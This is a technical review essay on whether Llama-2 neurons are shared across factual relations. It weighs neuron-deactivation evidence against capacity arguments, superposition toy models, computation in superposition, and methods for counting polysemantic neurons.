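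Switching off just the top 50 neurons on the star_constellation list badly hurts accuracy on constellations. The drop on landmark_continent may come entirely from some of the other 2,950 neurons on the list. The two relations would then depend on different neurons from the same list. Those that affect landmark_continent need not be on that relation's own list, since a fixed cut-off leaves so much out.

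The inference is even harder to make because the effect of switching off neurons is cumulative. For most relations, accuracy falls substantially only when thousands of neurons are switched off. Switching off the 297 shared neurons alone would therefore probably do little damage, unless they include the most important ones. If switching off 3,000 neurons for one relation lowers accuracy on another, the 2,703 neurons that the relations do not share are at least as likely to be the cause.

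A direct test would not be difficult. For a pair of relations A and B, one could switch off three sets of neurons in turn:

- only the neurons that are on both lists
- all the neurons on A's list except the shared ones
- the same number of A's neurons as in the overlap, chosen at random from those that are not shared

If the shared neurons serve both relations, switching them off should lower accuracy on both, and by more than switching off the random set does. Switching off only the rest of A's list should avoid most of the harm that the full list does to B. This second run is more informative when the overlap is small, since a few hundred neurons may have too little effect to measure on their own. Seeing the difference clearly would also require more than 50 facts per relation.

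Liu and colleagues already used a version of this technique when they switched off neurons 1,001 to 3,000 separately. But they report no such test for shared neurons in the preprint or in the abstract of the published version, where they write only that neurons "can be shared" across relations.

Later work supports some form of sharing between relations. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reports that a large set of linear maps, one for each relation, is highly compressible. That would be hard to achieve if the maps had nothing in common. But each map summarises what many parts of the model do together, so the result doesn't show whether any single neuron serves more than one relation.

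Attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer, may also carry information about relations. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input) to recognise which relation a text expresses. They compared signals from the feed-forward layers with signals from attention heads, and found that what each head adds to the residual stream was a comparatively good basis for telling relations apart.

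Yet when Liu and colleagues drew their 3,000 neurons only from the attention matrices, switching them off did not consistently lower accuracy on the relation itself. This is compatible with Popovič and Färber's result, because they looked at the combined output of whole heads, while Liu and colleagues looked at single outputs of the attention matrices. A probe also measures whether information about the relation is present, while deactivation measures whether the model can answer without those neurons. Average precision, the score used to make all the neuron lists, like a probe, measures whether the information is present.

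## Does a limited number of neurons force sharing?

Liu and colleagues attribute neuron versatility to a shortage of neurons, but a finite number can still be enough for each relation to have its own. That depends on how many neurons each relation takes up and how many relations the model has learned.

### Counting the places

The 12 relations don't have to share neurons with each other. Each relation's list has 3,000 neurons, so 12 lists with no overlap would contain 36,000, or 4.3% of the 7B model's 835,584 feed-forward neurons. The 7B model has room for 278 separate lists of this length, and the 13B model has room for 436. Relation neurons cluster in the middle layers, but even 8 of the 7B model's 32 layers could hold 69 separate lists.

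These figures depend on how many neurons Liu and colleagues chose to list for each relation. Switching off 50 neurons is enough to damage star_constellation badly, and the 7B model would have room for 16,711 separate lists of that length. It would have room for only 83 lists of 10,000 neurons.

The argument is stronger if we count everything else the model does, because the same neurons also have to handle grammar, arithmetic and everything else in the training text. Wikidata has thousands of relations, which it calls properties, but many only record an item's number in some other catalogue, and a language model has probably learned few of those. There is also no natural way to count relations. "Father" and "mother" could be two relations, or one relation (parent) combined with gender, and anyone can define a new one, such as the country where a company's founder was born. But only the relations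 that the model represents separately take up capacity.

Suppose a model has N neurons and R relations, each with a list of k neurons. The average neuron is then on Rk/N lists. If Rk is larger than N, some lists must overlap. The total overlap is smallest when every neuron is on the same number of lists, and the average pair of lists then shares

minimum average overlap = (R × k²/N − k) / (R − 1)

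For the 7B model and lists of 3,000 neurons, this gives:

| Number of relations | Lists per neuron, on average | Minimum average overlap between two lists |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 278 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 3,000 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 35.9 | 10.5 |

As we add relations, each neuron ends up on more lists, but the minimum overlap for an average pair of relations stays below k²/N, or about 11 neurons, the same as for two random lists. If all the lists had to fit into 8 layers, the limit would be 43. Yet person_occupation and person_sport_position share 297 neurons. The limited number of neurons could explain a background of small overlaps, but not the large ones.

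### Feature capacity

So far a neuron has been either on a list or not. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat sharing as a matter of degree. They describe each feature i by a direction w_i, which lists how strongly the feature drives each neuron in a layer, and define its capacity as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The dot product w_i · w_j multiplies two directions entry by entry and adds up the results. It is zero if the directions are at right angles. The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including feature i, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, or a whole dimension to itself. Overlap with other features makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. If the network does not represent a feature, w_i is zero and the capacity is 0 by definition.

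If two features share a single dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Changing w₁ to 2 raises the first feature's capacity to 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and lowers the second's to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the total is still 1.

In general, the capacities in a layer with D dimensions can't add up to more than D. To see why, we can read feature i by measuring the layer's activity along w_i. The reading is a mixture of all N features, with feature j weighted by w_i · w_j. These N weights form an arrow in a space with one axis per feature, and C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and axis i. C_i equals 1 only if the reading contains nothing but feature i.

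Every reading comes from the same D numbers, so all N arrows lie in a flat slice of that space with at most D dimensions. Within the slice, the direction closest to axis i is that axis's shadow, so if each axis has length 1, each capacity is at most the squared length of its axis's shadow. The squared lengths of all N shadows add up to the dimension of the slice. (With three axes and a plane, they add up to 2 however we tilt the plane.) The capacities therefore add up to at most D.

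The capacities can also add up to less than the number of dimensions. If two features are at right angles in a plane and a third feature of the same length lies halfway between them, their capacities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to about 1.83 instead of 2.

### Which features get a whole dimension

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Scherlis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed total capacity among features to minimize the loss. The best division depends on each feature's marginal value, which is how much a little extra capacity for that feature would reduce the loss. Features that share dimensions must have equal marginal values, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above this common level when its capacity reaches 1, and it gets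 no capacity if even the first bit would be worth less than that level.

They then solved a small example exactly. The network has to compute v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where the x values are independent features and v_i is the importance of feature i, but it has fewer neurons than features. The result depends on the kurtosis k of the features, which is high when most of their variation comes from rare, large values. Sparse features have high kurtosis. If k is above 3, the best allocation is

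C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The number λ is a cut-off, chosen so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and any feature with an importance of at least λ gets a whole dimension. If k is below 3, the most important features get one dimension each and the network ignores the rest.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions for representing four features, and each feature takes uniformly distributed values when active. Each feature's kurtosis is then 1.8 divided by the fraction of inputs on which it is active.

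| Importance | Capacity if active on 80% of inputs | Capacity if active on 16% | Capacity if active on 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Sparsity changes the allocation because overlap does less harm when features are rarely active together. The loss in this example has one term for how far each feature's effect is from the correct size and another for interference between features. As features become sparser, the first term matters more, so it is worth representing an extra feature even if it overlaps with others. When features are active most of the time, giving a feature the second half of a dimension helps more than giving it the first half, so it is better not to split a dimension between features.

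This version of the budget argument is better because it explains when a shortage leads to sharing and shows that the network may instead leave some features out. However, it needs care when applied to relations, because the example assumes independent features. A text that mentions someone's father is more likely to mention their mother too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that capacity describes only the geometry of the directions. A feature's capacity doesn't show how accurately the network can recover it or whether later layers use it.

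### Local and distributed codes

Capacity is a share of a dimension, which need not correspond to a single neuron. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a layer with two neurons. Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so each feature has a capacity of 1, even though both neurons respond to both features. Two relations could therefore share every neuron on their lists without reducing each other's capacity.

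A local code gives each relation its own neurons, while a distributed code represents each relation as a pattern across many neurons, each of which takes part in many patterns. With 20 neurons, a local code that uses one neuron per relation can represent 20 relations, while a code that uses a different combination of three neurons for each relation can represent 1,140. In the 7B model, the number of possible sets of 3,000 neurons has more than 8,600 digits.

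The number of neurons therefore limits a local code but hardly limits the number of patterns in a distributed one. A distributed code works by sharing neurons between patterns, so it would share them even if there were more than enough. Patterns can become ambiguous when several are active together. If the combinations 1-2-3 and 4-5-6 are both on, the same six neurons are active as for 1-2-4 and 3-5-6, so the two cases can't be distinguished by which neurons are on.

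Shi and colleagues review a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) on how wide a layer must be, where width is the number of dimensions. For a single linear map to recover every feature to a fixed accuracy, the width must grow roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A question about a company's chief executive involves few relations, so a layer could in principle distinguish far more relations than it has neurons. However, the result describes the best possible design, which training may not find.

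Liu and colleagues' deactivation tests fit a distributed code fairly well, since accuracy on most relations falls substantially only when thousands of neurons are turned off. A local code with a large group of dedicated neurons for each relation would produce similar results, but then the lists of neurons for different relations shouldn't overlap much.

### Facts per parameter

Parameters, mostly the weights in a model's matrices, may be a better measure of its limited capacity than neurons. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store per parameter. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and trained models on them from scratch. Most of the models were versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters.

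They measured knowledge in bits. If there are 300 possible universities, naming the right one takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits, and a model that always names it correctly has stored that many. One person's attributes, not counting the name, total 47.6 bits. After the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, the best ones stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter.

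The figure of 2 bits also held when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of attributes per person from 1 to 50. Each attribute is effectively a relation, so this directly tests whether additional relations need much capacity beyond what their facts take up, and apparently they don't. By their formula, if the relation "university" is added for a million people, the facts take up 8.2 million bits. The list of 300 possible answers adds only about 21,000 bits, assuming that each name has five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

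Their results also show that facts can be stored in attention layers as well as in feed-forward neurons. With 1,000 exposures, models without feed-forward layers stored about as much per parameter as models with them. With 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers reduced storage per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

At 2 bits per parameter, we can estimate whether a relation's facts would fill its neuron list. Liu and colleagues' dataset has 947 landmarks and seven possible continents, so storing all the answers takes at most 947 × log₂ 7 ≈ 2,700 bits. A list of 3,000 gate_proj neurons in the 7B model has 12.3 million incoming weights, which could hold 24.6 million bits, or the continents of almost 9 million landmarks. Real training text is less favourable than invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures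 when seven-eighths of the training text was useless. At that rate, the same weights could still hold the continents of about 220,000 landmarks. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how much storage a relation needs.

Storage is scarce for all facts taken together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, over 140 times the size of Llama-2-7B, to memorise every fact in Wikidata in 100 passes over the data. But a model that reaches its capacity can lack some facts instead of sharing neurons between them. The same paper cites Morris and colleagues (2025), who estimate that GPT-style models can store 3.6 bits per parameter and report that models memorise until they are full and only then begin to generalise. If reaching capacity pushes a model towards general patterns, it might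 also push related relations onto shared neurons, though the finding is about memorisation and not about relations.

A relation neuron presumably helps compute answers, which is different from storing them. Shi and colleagues discuss a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) for networks that compute many logical combinations of sparse inputs. A layer with m neurons can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with m. But a network design with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features if it has to handle every task in a certain family. This is close to the number of weights, which grows with m². The number of neurons therefore limits computation too, but the limit is much higher than one relation per neuron, and doubling the width almost quadruples it.

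### Wider models and rarer relations

If a shortage of neurons causes sharing, wider models should share less. Switching off another relation's neurons does mostly harm the 13B model less than the 7B model. But 3,000 neurons are a smaller fraction of the larger model, so this difference could appear even if both models organised their relations in the same way.

The prediction is also less certain than it looks. Suppose we add a third dimension to the capacity example in which features are active on 16% of inputs. The feature with importance 4 now gets a whole dimension, and the capacity of the one with importance 2 rises from 0.25 to 0.95. But the feature that the network used to ignore now gets a capacity of 0.05. Likewise, a larger language model learns facts that a smaller one leaves out, and these may take up much of the extra room.

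More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues describe. Kong's group split neurons into a larger number with fewer connections each, while keeping the number of non-zero parameters fixed. On tasks with logical formulas, this lowered their measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when there were many features per neuron. So the number of neurons seems to matter apart from the number of parameters. But the change also made the connections sparser, and the experiment didn't involve relations in a language model.

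Shi and colleagues also report that when Gurnee and colleagues (2023) switched off a single neuron for French text, the loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A larger model may spread each feature over more neurons, which would make each one less important but not more specialised. This could be another reason why deactivation harms the 13B model less. Testing the effect of width properly would require training several models on the same data, changing only the width, and comparing lists that cover the same percentage of neurons in each.

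Rare relations should share neurons more than common ones do. They contribute less to the loss, so training gives them less capacity, and they are seldom active at the same time as other features, so overlap causes less interference. But a relation that is rare enough will get no capacity at all, so we should expect the most sharing among moderately rare relations, not the rarest.

Liu and colleagues' data on fact frequency don't test this, because they cover differences between facts within a relation, not between relations. Rare facts may fail more easily after deactivation just because the model had learned them less well, as Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure for 100 exposures suggests. A better test would count how often each relation appears in a large body of text and compare this with how many other lists its neurons are on. But even a strong effect of rarity would be hard to detect,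 because there are only 12 relations and the number of subjects and answers they share varies so much.

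## How superposition lets relations share neurons

Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a network should ideally divide its dimensions among features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to see what they do in practice. When features are rare enough, these networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Networks with a suitable hidden layer also develop neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

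### The toy model

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 if the feature is absent and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden vector h with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden space. The transposed matrix Wᵀ reads the features back by measuring how far h points along each direction. The list b adds a constant, called a bias, to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the average of

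loss = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i stands for how much feature i would help a real model with its task.

In their opening example, Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five features of different importance, with only two hidden dimensions:

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| 100% | The two most important features get a dimension each, and the other three are missing |
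| 20% | The four most important features form two pairs with opposite directions, and the fifth is missing |
| 10% | All five features are present, and their directions form a pentagon |

A network without the ReLU only ever represented as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were. The reason lies in feature interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. If feature j is active, it changes the reading of feature i by (w_i · w_j)x_j, where w_i and w_j are the two directions. For a network without the ReLU, the loss then behaves like

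Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, but the second grows as their directions overlap more. Without the ReLU, representing an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than it increases the second.

The ReLU removes some of the interference. If two directions point away from each other, an active feature pushes the reading of the other one below zero, and the ReLU sets it to 0, the correct value. A negative bias can also remove small positive errors. Neighbouring directions of length 1 in a regular pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so a fully active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 would remove these readings, but it would also lower the correct one from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks compensate with longer directions.

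*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) illustrates the threshold with two neurons in an image model. One responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and the other to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a later neuron for cars receives input from both, while neurons for clocks or dumbbells receive input from only one, which may be too little to activate them. A language model could identify a relation in the same way, by combining several neurons that each serve other relations too.

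### Two relations in one dimension

The simplest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and any value between 0 and 1 is then equally likely. If their weights are +1 and −1 and the bias is 0, we get

h = x₁ − x₂

x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both readings are correct when only one feature is active. For example, h is 0.7 when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0, and h is −0.4 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.4. Errors arise only when both features are active. If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.4, the readings are 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two values.

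The squared errors therefore add up to twice the square of the smaller value. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, that square averages 1/6, so the average error when both features are active is 1/3. Both are active with probability p², which gives

loss from sharing = p²/3

The network could instead keep one feature and always guess the other's mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the missing feature:

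loss from keeping one = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing is better if p is below 4/7. The loss from keeping one feature is (1/p − 3/4) times the loss from sharing, or about 19 times at p = 0.05 and about 1,000 times at p = 0.001.

The ReLU is essential here too. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. Across the two features, that loss adds up to the whole variance of one, so without the ReLU, sharing would do no better than dropping a feature.

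The threshold of 4/7 depends on details of the set-up. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which features are either on or off and the network outputs 0 for a missing feature. In that version, sharing is better below a threshold of 1/2. If the network output the mean instead, the threshold would be 1/3. In all three versions, sharing is better if the features are rare enough.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied how often the features were active and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on these settings, the second feature was left out, shared the dimension with the first or had it to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were fairly sharp. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for the case without biases. He found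 that the best weights can differ somewhat from +1 and −1, and that when both features are important and often active, the network may give them nearly equal weights, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Suppose the two features are relations that seldom matter at the same position in a text, such as star_constellation and landmark_continent. A single number could represent both, with positive values for constellations and negative values for continents. If each relation matters at one position in a thousand, independently of the other, both matter at one in a million. Setting the number to zero would erase both relations, and a model that relied on it would get worse at both kinds of question. This would be consistent with the damage to both relations that Liu and colleagues report.

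Their neuron lists could easily miss this kind of sharing, however, because a neuron with opposite signs for two relations would rank near the top for one and near the bottom for the other. It would count as specific to the first relation only, though switching it off would harm both. Superposition could therefore link relations whose lists barely overlap. This is most plausible for up_proj and down_proj neurons, because the model can use their negative outputs just as well as their positive ones.

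### When neurons enter the picture

The toy model so far has directions but no neurons in any useful sense. Suppose four features form two opposite pairs in a two-dimensional hidden space. If the pairs lie along the axes, each coordinate responds to two features. Rotating all four directions by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to all four features. The rotation doesn't change any dot product in WᵀW, so the network produces exactly the same outputs. Directions overlap in both versions, but the number of features per coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

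To give the network a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They gave this network ten features and five neurons, with each feature three-quarters as important as the one before. Small networks like this one often get stuck in poor solutions, so they trained 1,000 of them for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss.

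| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons represent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | – |
| About 20% to 50% | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 features in 5 neurons |

Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons thus coexist over a wide range, and the most important features are the last to lose their own neurons. When two neurons represent three features, one feature activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both. In the last row, five neurons represent ten features, one for each possible pair of neurons, so each neuron serves four features.

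This network has a weakness as a model of computation, because it only has to copy its input and gains nothing from the hidden ReLU. Given the chance, it keeps its neurons in the positive range, where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to output the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. This requires the ReLU, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

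Without sharing, each feature takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative ones, so the network's 40 neurons could have served only 20 of the 100 features. The network did not share neurons between features when features were active on at least 30% of inputs. At 1%, many neurons still served a single feature while others served many. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

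Many neurons in this network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. The main feature produced almost all of their strongest activations, and the others produced weaker ones. If relation neurons are similar, Liu and colleagues' method may miss much of their versatility. For example, a neuron might have a large weight for organic chemistry and a small one for constellations. None of the 12 relations involves organic chemistry, so on their prompts the neuron would respond weakly to constellations and hardly at all to anything else. It could still top the star_constellation list, because average precision doesn't depend on the size of the outputs. The count of neurons shared among the 12 relations would then not reflect this neuron's main role.

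Elhage and colleagues also traced how some of the shared neurons computed their outputs. One type had incoming weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and outgoing weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but also a false output of 4 for B. When B is −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, which gives the correct output of 1 for B and a smaller false output of 1/4 for A. Another neuron removes the large error by responding to A and strongly suppressing B's output.

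The suppressing neuron responds to A and keeps it from disturbing B's output, so switching the neuron off would damage that output whenever A is active. A deactivation test can therefore link a neuron to a relation it does not represent. A neuron in a language model might likewise respond to one relation and keep it from disturbing another.

### Which relations should share

The two-feature calculation assumed that the features are independent. To allow any amount of co-occurrence, we can let r be the share of one feature's appearances in which the other is also active. Sharing with weights +1 and −1 then gives an error of rp/3. The network could also merge the two features by giving both the weight 1/√2, which preserves their sum but loses their difference. The error is then p/3 − rp/4.

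For features active on 5% of inputs, the losses multiplied by 1,000 are:

| How often one feature appears with the other (r) | Opposite weights | Merged | Keep one, guess the other's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| 5% of the time (independent) | 0.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Half the time | 8.3 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| Always | 16.7 | 4.2 | 16.0 |

Two features that never occur together can share a dimension at no cost. Merging becomes better than opposite weights when r exceeds 4/7.

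Networks with more dimensions can also avoid putting relations that often appear together in the same dimension. Suppose there are two dimensions for four relations, each active on 5% of inputs. The relations person_father and person_mother appear together 40% of the time, as do star_constellation and another relation about stars, while relations about people are independent of those about stars. The total loss is 0.0133 if each dimension holds two relations about the same subject with opposite weights, but 0.0017 if each holds one relation about people and one about stars.

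The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained follow the same pattern. Features that tend to occur together get directions at right angles if there is room. Otherwise they point in similar directions, and when there is least room they merge. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. With two groups of ten co-occurring features and only ten dimensions, the directions within each group were nearly at right angles, and the overlap was between directions from different groups.

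The theory therefore explains why weakly related relations might share neurons. For example, few sentences require both a star's constellation and a landmark's continent. The theory explains large overlaps less well, such as those between person_father and person_mother or between the two company relations, because these relations often occur in the same texts.

Such overlaps look more like merging, or like a common feature such as "this is about a company". Shi and colleagues also review work by Prieto and colleagues (2026), who found that when features occur together, each can help the network reconstruct the others. The directions of these features form clusters when space is tightly limited. This is still superposition if the directions overlap and the network can recover each feature. The overlap between the lists doesn't contradict the preference for right angles, since two directions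 at right angles can use all the same neurons.

In the toy model, two features occur together only if they are active in the same hidden vector, and Llama-2 computes a separate vector for every token. A biography may mention both parents, but after "her father was" the model has to predict only one name. If the model activates a relation only where it is needed, even person_father and person_mother could be active at different positions, and the theory would allow them to share neurons with opposite weights. Predicting whether they do would require measuring how often the model represents both relations at the same position.

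The theory also doesn't explain why star_constellation should share neurons with landmark_continent in particular. Thousands of other rare features would suit equally well, and two models with different random starting values could easily pair it with different ones. Yet accuracy on landmark_continent drops in both the 7B and the 13B model. Elhage and colleagues note that co-occurrence patterns strongly affect which features end up together, so the pairing could recur for that reason. But the shared notion of location that Liu and colleagues suggest would explain this more directly.

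Feature interference doesn't readily explain neuron interference, in which accuracy rises after neurons are deactivated. Each test prompt asks about one relation, so features for unrelated relations should mostly be inactive and cause little error. The 7B model's gain on landmark_continent when the landmark_country neurons are deactivated may be an exception, because a landmark's name could activate the feature for its country even when the prompt asks about its continent. But the country and continent features would then often be active together, and training tends to reduce interference between such features.

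### Storing features and computing with them

Relation neurons are supposed to help the model find an answer, whereas most of these toy networks only have to reconstruct their input. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) object that earlier toy models involve almost no computation or do part of it outside superposition. They study a network that receives many on/off features and has to compute the logical AND of every pair. Looking up a fact has a similar form. If the subject is NVIDIA and the relation is company_ceo, the answer is Jensen Huang.

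A network needs more neurons to compute features than to store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. This means a design of fixed depth and precision needs at least about √(d′ log d′) neurons to be able to compute any chosen list of d′ ANDs, while the number needed to store d′ sparse features grows only like log d′. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any such list with on the order of √d′ × log d′ neurons when at most two inputs are active.

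| For one million features, ignoring constant factors | Approximate width |
|---|---|
| Storing them | 20 |
| Computing them, lower bound | 4,500 |
| Computing them, known construction | 20,000 |

Even the largest of these widths is far below one neuron per output, so neurons can be shared in computation as well as in storage. But the lower bound applies to a design that can handle every list. A network with one fixed task, such as Hänni and colleagues' task, in which the output always covers all pairs, may need fewer neurons.

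In their construction, each neuron receives input from a random selection of features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of them are present. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons connected to both. A neuron connected to NVIDIA, company_ceo, Elbe and landmark_continent would activate for a question about NVIDIA's chief executive and for one about which continent the Elbe is on. Such neurons are polysemantic by design, and averaging over many of them cancels most of the error. But the mathematical guarantee applies only to extremely wide networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that with one million input features, one factor in the required width is already about 25 billion.

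Liu and colleagues' method would probably miss most neurons of this type. A neuron that activates for company_ceo only when the subject is NVIDIA or one of a few other companies would not activate on most company_ceo prompts, so it would get a low score. The neurons on their lists should respond to the relation regardless of the subject. They would correspond to the inputs of the AND between relation and subject rather than its output, so the theory of storage may describe them better than the theory of computation. Neurons that combine the relation with a subject could be shared much more widely without appearing on any list.

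There is also some doubt about whether training produces computation in superposition at all. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the set-up, which unintentionally mixed the inputs into the target outputs. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

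Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repeated the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network again served half the features and dropped the others. They then replaced the square with the fourth power, which penalises large errors, such as those from dropping a feature completely, much more heavily. With this change, the network served all 100 features, using 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activity onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

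A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't always lead to shared computation. On this task, the same 50 neurons produced sharing or neglect depending on how training weighed the errors. The task matters too, since the absolute-value network did share under a squared error. Language models train on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token, and these experiments don't show whether that loss leads to sharing or neglect.

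*The Ball and the Box*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, warns against inferring the mechanism from a count of dimensions, because a layer much narrower than its number of features is consistent with several mechanisms. The same caution applies to arguments from the number of relations and neurons in Llama-2. There is still little evidence about how large language models compute. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports signs that such models correct errors in individual features. Networks that compute in superposition over many layers would need something like this, because small errors would otherwise build up.

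### From toy networks to Llama-2

Elhage and colleagues expected some of their results to hold in real models: superposition, the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps a link with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes, such as pentagons, and the way features jump between arrangements during training. They were also unsure how far the orderly codes in the hidden-layer network, such as one pair of neurons for each feature, would generalise. Their results therefore give little reason to expect that relations in Llama-2 form pentagons or that each relation uses a fixed number of neurons.

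In the toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, which suggested that training a network to resist them would reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this and found that the effect depends on how demanding the task is for the size of the network. When the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, this training could increase the number of features instead.

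Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated some of the basic results. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between dropping, sharing and dedicating a dimension look quite different with other activation functions. Llama-2 uses SiLU, which turns an interfering signal of −1 into −0.27, whereas a ReLU turns it into 0. Multiplying by the up value can then shrink or enlarge the remaining error. The threshold of 4/7 therefore doesn't apply to Llama-2, and nobody can yet calculate how rare two relations must be before the model benefits from having them share a neuron.

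## How polysemantic neurons are identified and counted

Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy networks, so they could count how many each neuron served. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained model, so researchers have to infer a neuron's features from the inputs that activate it. The results depend heavily on how they do this. For the same layer of the same image model, one group classed 31% of neurons as polysemantic and another classed about 85%.

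### Matching a neuron to labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied ResNet-18, an image model trained to recognise scenes such as bathrooms and airports. They examined the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer, where each neuron has a separate output for every area of the image. To interpret these outputs, they used images in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,105 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

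Their method first reduces a neuron's outputs to yes or no. A pixel counts as active if the neuron's output there is among its highest 0.5%. The next step compares the active pixels with those that carry a certain label:

IoU = (pixels both active and labelled) / (pixels active, labelled or both)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the neuron is active on exactly the labelled pixels and 0 if it is active on none of them.

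An earlier method, Network Dissection, labels each neuron with the single concept that has the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas also allow formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Because there are too many formulas to try, Mu and Andreas keep the ten best single concepts, combine each with other concepts, keep the ten best results and repeat. The final formulas contain up to ten concepts.

One of the formulas they found was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To see how the search might arrive at it, suppose that a neuron is active on 50 pixels and that no pixel has both the water and the river label:

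| Formula | Pixels that fit | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 60 | 30 | 30/80 = 0.38 |
| water OR river | 80 | 42 | 42/88 = 0.48 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 50 | 40 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

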